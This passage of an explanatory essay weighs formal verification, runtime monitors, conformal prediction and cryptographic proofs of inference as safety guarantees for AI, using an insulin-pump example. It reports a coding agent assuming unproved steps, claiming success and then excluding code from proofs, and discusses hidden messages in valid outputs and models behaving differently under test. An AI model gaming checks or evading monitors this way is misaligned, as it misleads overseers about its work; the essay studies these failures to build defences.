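where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half, so the same answer still wins, as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

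Nobody knows p exactly, but the rule of three gives a bound. If 3,000 noisy copies all produce the same answer, p is at least 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence, and the answer is stable up to a distance of 3.09σ. With 30,000 unanimous copies, the distance grows only to 3.72σ. This guarantee is probabilistic and can fail if the sample is unrepresentative. The assumptions behind the rule of three hold by design here, because the system itself draws the noise independently from a known distribution, whereas road tests and simulated patients often violate them.

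The method works for any classifier that is practical to run thousands of times for each input, so it scales much further than exact verification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and reached a certified accuracy of 49 per cent for changes of up to 0.5 in total distance. The protected region is still small, because a change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical ImageNet input, alters each value by about a third of one brightness step out of 255. More noise would enlarge the region but obscure the image and lower accuracy. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a manufacturer that deployed the network without the vote to save time would lose it.

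### Language models

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first end-to-end verification of a language model with 124 million parameters, the smallest version of GPT-2. OpenAI released that model in 2019. GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion parameters, and the largest open models now have more than a trillion.

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, and the method covers only slight changes to those numbers. The changes are typically 3 to 7 per cent as large as the smallest change that would turn one word into another, so the certificate covers no sentence except the original. Part of the calculation uses a sampled estimate of the error, multiplied by a safety factor, so the result is weaker than a strict proof. On a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters, the method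 certified 41 per cent of cases, although an extensive search for failures suggested that up to 91 per cent might hold. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

Proving guarantees that cover real changes of wording is much harder. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports that, in tests on tiny two-layer text models, interval bounds certified nothing for models with ordinary training when the inputs could vary by synonyms. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow for synonyms in GPT-2 but check its layers one at a time, because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. They hope to chain these results together, but for one layer they examined, the region they could handle was five times too small.

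Some of the desired properties are false, so even better verifiers could not prove them. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases. Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, so some of those changes may be appropriate, which makes it unclear what property a verifier should check.

Even if verifiers could handle models of any size, they would still lack a specification to check. To prove that a language model gives only safe answers, someone would have to write a formula that separates safe answers from unsafe ones. But a nurse and a person in crisis may type the same question about a lethal dose, and the same answer may help the nurse and endanger the person in crisis. Researchers also lack a stable way to measure qualities like safety. Song and colleagues note that evaluations of AI systems'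 values can give very different results depending on simple choices in experimental design. A developer could define an answer as safe if a second network classifies it as safe, but a proof would then show only that the second network accepts every answer the model gives, including any unsafe answer it misclassifies.

The safeNLP benchmark shows how much researchers have to simplify a question about language before they can prove an answer. Its two small classifiers identify users asking whether they are talking to a robot and users asking for medical advice. A separate language model turns a sentence and several rephrasings of it into points in a 30-dimensional space. Researchers draw the smallest box around those points and use a verifier to check whether the classifier labels every point inside correctly. The best verifiers settled all 1,080 cases and found at least one mislabeled point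 in 662 of them. However, a mislabeled point may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rephrasing may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that turns sentences into points.

### Small controllers and narrow properties

Many consequential systems are very different from language models. An insulin pump's dosing network could be as small as those in ACAS Xu, with a handful of inputs whose limits engineers know. Verifiers already handle such networks well. In one competition benchmark, which combines small controllers with models of the machines they control, verifiers must determine whether a safety condition holds in every state within stated limits. Three verifiers settled all 12 cases, proving the condition in six and refuting it in six. The third premise is true for properties like these, which someone can state in terms of a small network's inputs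 and outputs. An absolute guarantee covering even the rarest inputs is available for them.

How much a proof adds depends on the property. A proof that the pump's dose never exceeds its ceiling would add little, because a simple cut-off in ordinary code can enforce that limit. Proofs about the network are more useful for properties that a cut-off cannot enforce. For example, a doctor might want to know that a lower glucose reading never leads to a larger dose when everything else is equal. A cut-off that checks only the current dose cannot enforce this, because the property depends on the network's responses to two different readings.

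Trained networks do not obey such rules automatically. The 2026 competition included 50 questions about whether the outputs of ACAS Xu networks move in only one direction as an input rises, and verifiers found a counterexample for every one. A manufacturer that found such counterexamples before release could retrain the network, so the search would be useful even if it never produced a complete proof.

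Most of the competition's questions concern the network alone. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al., 2026) describes a companion competition that examines the controller together with the system it steers, where each output affects the next input. This is closer to what a patient cares about, but the proof's value depends on how accurately that system is modeled. In the drone benchmark in the table above, the model is a small neural network trained to approximate the physics of flight, and the proof of stability applies to that approximation.

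## Proofs about the surrounding software and the outside world

Engineers may be able to prove that the system around a large model is safe even when nobody can prove anything useful about the model itself. A model acts only through other software, which carries its output to a pump, a bank account or a power station. Engineers can use that software to confine the model, check each of its answers, or take control away from it. This software can be small and consists of explicit rules, so it is much easier to reason about than a trained network.

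### Confining the model

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried confinement on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The programme began by giving professional hackers six weeks with the unmodified vehicles and their source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and could take over a small quadcopter in flight. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) reports that they could also have crashed or diverted the Unmanned Little Bird, a self-flying Boeing helicopter with room for two pilots.

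The HACMS teams then rebuilt much of the software on top of seL4, a *microkernel*. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which program can use which memory and devices. Under seL4, a program can act on an object only if it holds a *capability*, a record that identifies the object and lists what the program may do with it. If the camera software holds no capability for the flight computer, no code running inside the camera software can send the flight computer a command.

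Several proofs support this. One shows that the seL4 kernel's 10,000 lines of C code do only what its specification predicts. Others show that no program can gain more authority than the designers' access policy gives it, or change data that the policy protects. For one type of processor, another proof extends these results to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated the C. Engineers can therefore reason about a diagram of components and connections and rely on seL4 to enforce it. On the quadcopter, every command to the flight computer had to pass through a component that checked whether it came from the real ground station.

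In the next test, DARPA gave the hackers full control of the partition that ran the camera software. After six weeks they had not escaped from it or disturbed the flight controls. In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a mission in Arizona while rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA (2025) states that nobody has successfully hacked the system since.

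On its own, a failed six-week attack is only a good test result, but the proofs also cover attacks that nobody tried. They still assume that the hardware works correctly, and they do not cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations. Such assumptions also mattered for CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it translates C programs correctly. When researchers tested C compilers on random programs, they found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. Six processor-years of testing found no wrong translations by the verified part.

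The same technique could keep an AI system that reads customers' emails away from a bank's payment software. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked areas of AI security by importance. Formal verification of security properties, such as a proof that a system cannot copy itself out of its environment, came ninth.

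However, confinement does not check the data sent over a permitted connection. Klein and colleagues note that a hacked camera could still send false data to the navigation software, which therefore has to check it. In the insulin pump, seL4 could stop the dosing network from disabling the alarm but not from requesting a harmful dose, because the network needs that connection to request doses.

### Checking each answer

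An *output checker* is a small program that accepts a model's answer only if the model also supplies a certificate proving that the answer meets the specification. Nobody has to trust the model or understand how it found the answer.

Suppose that a large AI model designs a personal dosing rule for each wearer of the pump. Insulin stays active for hours, so doses accumulate, and the specification is that no more than 5 units may ever be active at once. The patient's body clears 2 per cent of the active insulin every five minutes. The model proposes a rule that never adds more than 0.1 units in that time. If I units are active now, the amount five minutes later is at most

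0.98 × I + 0.1.

This comes to 5 when I is 5, and to less when I is smaller. A patient who starts with at most 5 active units can therefore never have more, however long the pump runs. The model submits this argument as its certificate, and the checker only has to confirm one line of arithmetic and the starting amount.

In a system with hundreds of interacting quantities, it may take a long search to find a boundary that the system can never cross. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British government research programme, Ammann proposes using AI for the search and a small, trusted program to check the result. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check formal proofs.

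A hostile model might still use valid answers to send a hidden message. If 1,024 different answers would pass the checker, the choice among them can carry ten bits of information. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of this approach by Nora Ammann, suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only valid one. The model could then choose only whether to answer or decline.

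### Switching to a simpler controller

Rejecting an answer is not enough when the system has to keep acting. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. Engineers can instead use a *simplex architecture*, in which a monitor hands control from the complex controller to a simpler, trusted one while the simpler one can still keep the system safe.

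The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies every safety limit, and *recoverable* if the backup controller can keep the system within those limits. An aircraft flying towards a mountain is in an admissible state until it hits, but its state stops being recoverable once it is too close to climb or turn away. The monitor therefore has to switch before the next action could make the state unrecoverable.

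For the pump, the backup controller could simply give no insulin. Suppose that each active unit will eventually lower glucose by 40 milligrams per decilitre. Food and the sugar that the liver releases only raise glucose, so a monitor that guards against lows can ignore them. If the reading is G and I units are active, glucose will then fall no lower than

G − 40 × I.

With a reading of 150 and 2 active units, the lowest point is 70, above the danger line of 54, so the state is recoverable. If the network requests another 0.5 units, the lowest point would drop to 50, so the monitor blocks the dose and switches to the backup controller. Waiting until glucose approached 54 would not work, because the pump cannot remove insulin it has already injected.

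Aircraft already use this design. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic ground collision avoidance system whose backup controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that even the backup controller doesn't need to be formally verified in advance. Their monitor accepts a command only if the backup has a safe plan for what comes next. Otherwise, the system follows the last plan that passed this check. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, this provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control sometimes issued unsafe commands.

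The monitor works with a network of any size because it checks only the requested dose and its consequences. But it assumes that each unit lowers the reading by 40. If exercise raises that effect to 60, a patient with 2 active units can fall from a reading of 150 to 30, and the monitor would have classified the starting state as safe.

### The parts of a Guaranteed Safe AI system

Guaranteed Safe AI, the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, lets others inspect assumptions like this. It has three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the pump, it includes the figure of 40. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade versions of each component by how much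 safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component and scale | A weak version | A stronger version | The highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 0 to 5 | Trained black-box simulator (1) | Causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | No model, because the specification covers every possible world (5) |
| Specification, 0 to 7 | Rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets (2) | Hand-written rule for a limited property (3) | Complete account of what people might want in every context (7) |
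| Verifier, 0 to 10 | Ad hoc tests (1) | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever (6) | Sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

They think strong guarantees require a verifier of at least grade 8. At grade 8, the verifier can report after a limited time how much it has left unchecked. At grade 9, it gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, provided the world model is right.

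On these scales, the pump's dose ceiling needs no world model, whereas the limit on low glucose depends on a model of the body, and even a perfect verifier cannot make up for a poor model. The framework's own examples vary just as widely. In one, an AI translates a program into another programming language, and the main specification is that both versions behave alike. Researchers can already work on this with existing tools. Another example is a medical diagnosis system, which would need a model of the "complexities and nuances of human physiology and pathology", and nobody has such a model.

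### Whether the world model can be good enough

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified software on the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars, but their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that a model can be *sound* without being exact. A sound model may be vague, but the true behaviour always lies within the range it allows.

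In the pump example, the manufacturer could assume only that every patient clears at least 1 per cent of active insulin in five minutes, rather than exactly 2 per cent. With the same doses, the limit on active insulin rises from 5 units to 10, because 0.99 × 10 + 0.1 = 10. To bring the limit back to 5, the manufacturer has to halve the largest dose to 0.05 units. The proof then covers many more patients, but some of them will get less insulin than they need.

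Ammann is right that exactness is unnecessary. But soundness is also a claim about the world, and no proof can establish that every patient clears at least 1 per cent. If the manufacturer measured 3,000 randomly chosen patients and all of them did, then by the rule of three, up to one patient in 1,000 could still fall outside the model. On that evidence alone, even a flawless proof can't give patients a guarantee stronger than one in 1,000. Models of electrical circuits have much better support, because they rest on physical laws that people have tested in many other settings.

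Dickson also objects that advocates promise failure rates of zero. That misdescribes the proposal, which also allows probabilistic guarantees. Ammann gives the example of a guarantee that a component has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding a certain temperature. This answers the objection, but it also narrows the difference between the two camps, because such a bound may rest partly on the same sort of sampling as a test record.

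Another objection, from Dickson, is that predicting what a virus will do in a person would require impossibly detailed data about that person's body. Ammann answers that a sound model needs only a range for each starting value. If the pump's sensor can be wrong by 15, the monitor can treat a reading of 150 as 135 and allow a smaller dose. This works well as long as small uncertainties stay small, but in a chaotic system they grow quickly. An error of 1 per cent that doubles every day exceeds 100 per cent within a week. Ammann accepts that the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis where chaos does not dominate.

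Dickson expects any guarantees about physical behaviour to cover only short periods. That may be enough for a system with a good backup controller, because the monitor has to look only a few steps ahead and can repeat the check at each step. Short-term guarantees do not help with irreversible actions, such as a company shipping a dangerous DNA sequence to a customer, because no backup controller can undo them.

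DNA synthesis is also the example on which the two sides disagree most. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed machines that provably make only DNA that is safe for humans. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing tool used by about a million software developers, responds that this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson thinks it would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann proposes a narrower check that would compare every protein a virus can produce with every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus into a cell. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann grants that the wider system of defences that would build on this check is beyond current capabilities.

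Ammann's proposal is a good example of trading precision for soundness, but it would not prove that a virus is safe, because a virus that cannot enter human cells could still destroy crops. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof requires no model of the body, but it would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

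People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should contain a set of possible human behaviours, all of which the verifier has to consider, rather than predict what a person will do. For the pump, this set could include eating or skipping any meal. No dosing rule is safe if the set also includes injecting extra insulin by hand, but if it leaves that out, the proof does not apply to patients who do it. Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and for chatbots, whose safety nobody can formally specify. It suits electrical grids and supply chains better, partly because the behaviour of many people averages out.

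Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and would rather spend the time examining specific threats directly. Moving the problem can still be worthwhile, because a doctor can dispute the claim that every patient clears at least 1 per cent of active insulin, but not the weights of a neural network. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. That is a strong argument against replacing networks with hand-written rules, but not against adding a checker or a monitor, which leaves the network in place.

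The objections about exactness, certainty and starting data therefore barely weaken the framework. The objections that still hold concern the evidence that a world model is sound, irreversible actions, and uses that depend on individual behaviour or open-ended language. For those uses, the third premise holds only for narrow properties, such as which accounts an AI assistant can access, and not for the harm that people most want to prevent.

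### Proofs written by AI

The expert labour that proofs require used to be a serious objection too. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took two person-years to design and write, and another 11 to prove correct, with a proof of about 480,000 lines. They cite a 2006 estimate that fewer than 5,000 people in the world were experts in formal methods. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but expected its help with modelling and specification to come too late, perhaps only with superintelligence.

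AI now writes proofs in large quantities. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes how coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic produced security software, including encryption and internet protocols. A conventional program, the prover, checked 49,280 proof steps across almost 78,000 lines of code. Philipp chose the direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. One component took about six hours of supervision, while a similar one had taken a junior developer six weeks. From this single comparison, Philipp estimates that supervision takes 20 to 40 times less work than verification by hand.

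Most of these proofs are weaker than those for seL4. They show that a program will never crash from certain kinds of error, but not that it computes the right result. In one component, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key. Every proof passed, and the component's first exchange of messages with an independent implementation of the same protocol worked. The error became apparent only when the two programs could not exchange encrypted data. The proofs missed it because nobody had specified the correct order of the fields.

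The agent also instructed the prover to assume some steps it could not prove, and then reported success. Philipp banned this after a human reviewer noticed it, but the agent later excluded whole sections of code from the proof. An output checker that accepts certificates from an AI therefore has to reject unproved assumptions, and someone has to confirm that the proof covers all the code that matters.

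*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested how much software repair depends on the specification by giving Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, 500 real problems from open-source software. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every test were still faulty. Supplying a correct formal specification raised the share of problems the model solved from 85 to 95 per cent. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. Only 56 per cent of those specifications passed an audit, and most of the others failed because they covered just part of the required behaviour.

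A proof cannot reveal this kind of failure, because the program does meet the incomplete specification. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, call a proof of a narrower property than the one requested "worthless", although it "passes every check". That is too harsh when people know how narrow the property is, but the proof is dangerous if they mistake that property for the broader one. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of online banking software, the developer reviewed the specification instead of the code and relied on a proof that transfers never change the total amount of money. That proof rules out many errors, but not paying the wrong person, which also leaves the total unchanged. Once specifications grew beyond a few pages, the AI sometimes dropped parts of them without warning.

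AI can also help to write specifications. *Specula* (2026) describes a fully autonomous system that writes formal specifications for existing system software and uses them to look for errors. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains models to write specifications using conditions that a computer can run on examples, which makes some mistakes easy to detect. These methods work best where a program, a standard or a set of correct examples already shows what people want. No such reference exists for a model of a patient's body, so Dickson's objection about timing has failed for proofs and much ordinary software but still applies to medicine.

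### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. Its original plan included £18 million for machine-learning teams to train specialised AI systems to write models and proofs. Dalrymple cancelled that part in November 2025. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose AI systems had improved so much faster than expected that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to open-source tools for formal modelling and proof instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

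The programme has also given up part of its political aim. It had hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments to let powerful AI act only through gatekeepers, output checkers that verify its proposals. In the May 2026 plan, Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. This judgement about politics does not show that gatekeepers would fail. But voluntary gatekeepers protect people only from systems whose owners install them, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

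The programme starts with cybersecurity, where most of what engineers have to model is itself software. It plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds tools that help reviewers find hidden assumptions and missing cases before anyone relies on a proof.

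## Coverage guarantees and cryptographic proofs of computation

A proof that a system is safe needs a specification and often a model of the world, and for many uses nobody can supply them. Two other techniques need neither, and their developers also advertise them as guarantees or as "verifiable AI". *Conformal prediction* replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. *Proofs of computation* show that a particular model produced a particular output. Both work on models far too large for the verifiers described earlier, because they don't require analyzing how the model will behave.

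### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. Suppose the insulin pump also forecasts the patient's next glucose reading, five minutes ahead, and the manufacturer wants a range that contains the true reading 95 per cent of the time. The most common version of conformal prediction has four steps.

1. Collect *calibration cases* that played no part in training and whose outcomes are known. Here they are 999 forecasts, each made at a random time for a different patient.
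2. Give each case a score that measures how wrong the model was, such as the gap between the forecast and the actual reading.
3. Sort the n scores. If the tolerated error rate is α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 cases and an error rate of 5 per cent, that is 1,000 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score.
4. For a new patient, report every value that would score no more than the threshold. If the threshold is 12 and the forecast is 100, the range is 88 to 112.

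The method assumes that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely for the new case and the 999 old ones. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. It falls within the threshold if its rank is 950 or lower, and the probability of that is 950/1,000, or 95 per cent.

This argument does not depend on the quality of the model, so a poor model gets the same coverage as a good one, but with wider ranges. Coverage is therefore a probabilistic guarantee, while the width of the ranges depends on the model's performance. The guarantee also puts no limit on the size of a miss. At one forecast every five minutes, a pump with 95 per cent coverage would miss about 14 times a day, and the patient could not learn from the method whether a miss will be by 1 or by 50.

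The method also needs many calibration cases to show that failures are rare. To guarantee an error rate of at most α, it needs at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is 19 for an error rate of 5 per cent but 999,999 for one in a million.

### Coverage for groups and changing populations

The 95 per cent is an average over patients. If the ranges are right 97 per cent of the time for nine-tenths of patients and 77 per cent of the time for the rest, overall coverage is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 77 = 95 per cent. The manufacturer has kept its promise, even though the ranges are wrong almost eight times as often for patients in the smaller group.

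Romano, Barber and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they predicted Americans' use of medical services in *With Malice Toward None* (2020). With a target of 90 per cent, a single threshold covered 92 per cent of non-white people and 87 per cent of white people. Calculating a separate threshold for each group brought both to about 90 per cent, but widened the ranges for white people.

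Separate thresholds become impractical when groups are small or overlap. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès) describes a method that guarantees coverage for many overlapping groups at once, such as women, people over 65 and people with kidney disease, but someone still has to identify the groups. Statisticians have proved that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual patient and still give ranges narrow enough to be useful.

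Distribution shift breaks the assumption of exchangeability. If the manufacturer knows how the new patients differ from the old ones, it can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new patients. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) tested this on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. A deliberate shift reduced coverage from 90 to about 82 per cent, and weighting restored it. The correction works only if the relationship between the measurements and the outcome has stayed the same.

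Gibbs and Candès (2021) need no such knowledge for the method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, which adjusts the error setting after every prediction:

new setting = old setting + γ × (α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it did not. With γ = 0.005 and α = 0.05, a miss lowers the setting by 0.00475, which widens the next range. A hit raises it by 0.00025, so it takes 19 hits to cancel one miss. Whatever the data do, the share of misses over T predictions stays within 0.955/(0.005 × T) of the target. For a pump that makes 105,120 forecasts a year, that is within 0.2 percentage points.

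This is a strong result about the long run, but the misses could still cluster in the week when the patient has flu. The method also needs the true outcome soon after each prediction. The pump gets it in five minutes, but a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and never finds out what a rejected applicant would have done.

Conformal prediction can therefore support the third premise for common errors, averaged over a population or over time. It is useful for deciding when to hand a case to a doctor, because a very wide range means the model's forecast is too imprecise to act on. It cannot provide the guarantee about rare and severe failures that the argument mainly depends on.

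### How to show which model ran

Someone who sends a question to a hosted model sees only the answer. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, warn that a provider may substitute a smaller model to save money. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service or an attacker could also switch the model, and that detecting this from the output alone is unreliable. The three main ways to rule out substitution differ in whom the customer has to trust.

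The fastest method relies on trusted hardware. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. It calculates a fingerprint of the program and model loaded into it and signs the fingerprint with a key the manufacturer built in. The customer then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that the customer has to trust the chip maker and the implementation of the sealed area. The customer also has to trust anyone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from Intel server chips with equipment that cost less than $1,000. This is a serious weakness when the company under suspicion runs the machines.

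The second way is for someone else to run the same model on the same input and compare the outputs. Ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) make this difficult because they round numbers, so the result depends on the order in which they add them. A tiny difference can change one word, and then every word after it. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their company's product, which fixes the type of processor, the software versions, the order of additions and the random seed. They report identical outputs in all 10,000 runs on Nvidia's H100 chips, but no matches between an H100 and the older A100.

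Alves and colleagues write that a single honest checker is enough to detect fraud. Punishing fraud also requires a committee to confirm it, and the design assumes that honest parties hold two-thirds of the money staked on the system. The committee works inside trusted hardware. Operators lose a deposit if the committee finds against them, which deters cheating only if the deposit is large enough. If cheating gains $1,000 and the chance of a check is 1 per cent, the deposit must exceed $99,000. Deposits at that ratio could become expensive for AI agents with authority to make large payments.

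### Cryptographic proofs

The third way relies on mathematics instead of on a chip maker or an honest checker. A small example shows why checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Suppose that one layer of a network multiplies the inputs (5, 6) by weights arranged in two rows, (2, 1) and (3, 4). The correct outputs are 16 and 39. Beforehand, the customer secretly picks two random multipliers, say 7 and 2, and combines the rows into one:

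7 × (2, 1) + 2 × (3, 4) = (20, 15).

When the outputs arrive, the customer combines them in the same way to get 7 × 16 + 2 × 39 = 190. This should match the total from the combined row, which is also 20 × 5 + 15 × 6 = 190. If the provider had returned 40 instead of 39, the first total would have been 192. Wrong outputs pass only if their errors cancel. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, and if the multipliers come from two billion possible values, a provider who does not know them has about one chance in two billion of passing with wrong outputs.

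The customer needs only the combined row, no matter how many rows of weights there are. *Maverick* (2026) describes a system that delegates such multiplications to a server and checks the results. Its user can check Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 gigabytes, with 3.3 gigabytes of stored data.

A cryptographic proof lets anyone do the check later, without secret multipliers. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. It then commits to the intermediate numbers in the run. A scrambling function turns these commitments into random challenges, so the provider cannot adjust the numbers after seeing the challenges. For steps other than multiplication and addition, the proof shows that each input-output pair appears in a table of permitted pairs. A *zero-knowledge* proof does this without revealing the weights. The customer still has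 to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof.

The computing overhead of these proofs has recently fallen sharply. In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) put the typical overhead at a thousand times the original computation or more. By November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported that proving a run took only 41 to 50 times as long as performing it. FlashProve, a prototype by Anthropic and academic collaborators, handles a much larger model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 72 to 94 times. The table includes zkLLM, a system from 2024, for comparison.

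| System | Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 124 million | 22 seconds for one short input | Server CPU |
| zkLLM (2024) | Language model | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | One A100 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 59 seconds for one new token after 1,024 | One H100 |

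FlashProve's published speed of about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second counts the tokens in the prompt. Solberg explains that each proof, by default, checks only the one token that follows the prompt. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. A reply that was cut short still passes, so the proof would not reveal that a provider had removed a warning from the end of a medical answer.

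Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents and takes 19 seconds to check, but the file is 135 megabytes. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

Another, less obvious drawback of Sable and FlashProve is that they prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and differs slightly from the original. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at only 86 per cent of positions. For two related models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic fell by less than 2 percentage points. A regulator would therefore have to test and approve the whole-number version itself. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove ordinary runs without changing how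 the provider serves the model, but one proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds.

Companies have also started to sell proofs. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a start-up called Attestable announced $20 million of funding in August 2026 and claimed to have solved a problem that others thought impossible. It claims 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. This is plausible, since Sable's figures imply about 44 tokens per second for a model of similar size. But Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results, while Solberg and Anthropic have published code that others can run.

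Checks that need less computation provide weaker evidence. Anchuri and colleagues have the provider commit to every intermediate value, and then check only the units along a random path from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds. The method is good at catching a substantially different model, but the evidence that it resists cleverer cheating comes from experiments in which attempts to forge a run failed. *TOPLOC* stores a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens. In its tests it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, but checking the fingerprint requires a copy of the model.

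### What a faithful run is worth

None of these methods shows that the output is right. If the pump's approved network outputs a fatal dose, a valid proof shows only that the approved network produced that output. The same holds for a biased credit model or a language model that generates a nonexistent drug interaction. The proof also doesn't check whether the input is accurate, so it can be valid even if the calculation used a faulty sensor reading.

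Proofs of computation therefore do not directly support the third premise. They do support an assumption behind every other kind of evidence: that the system in use is the one somebody tested or verified. Anchuri and colleagues give the example of *fairwashing*, in which a company serves customers with a biased model but uses an unbiased one during an audit. If the regulator holds the commitment to the approved model, the company cannot switch models without failing the check.

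A regulator could demand proofs for a random sample of decisions instead of all of them. If a lender had to record and commit to all its model's answers, the regulator could then pick 300 at random and ask for proofs. By the rule of three, if the lender had used another model for at least 1 per cent of decisions, the sample would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. At Sable's price, the 300 proofs would cost about $19. A hospital could use the same method to check that a supplier had not switched to a cheaper model after winning the contract.

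Proofs can also cover test results. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove to an auditor that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose, without handing over the weights. Xia and colleagues report a proving time of 131 seconds for the main operations of one such check on a 13-billion-parameter model. The auditor no longer has to take the developer's word for the score, but the score still only measures performance. The proof also will not reveal whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, because the same model runs in testing and in use.

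## Whether monitoring after deployment can replace guarantees

When nobody can guarantee that a system won't cause the harm that matters, those who consider good performance sufficient would still release it, monitor it closely and withdraw it if it goes wrong. The fourth premise is that monitoring cannot replace the missing guarantee without allowing unacceptable harm. The amount of harm depends mostly on how many people a fault affects before anyone acts, which a hospital or regulator can estimate in advance.

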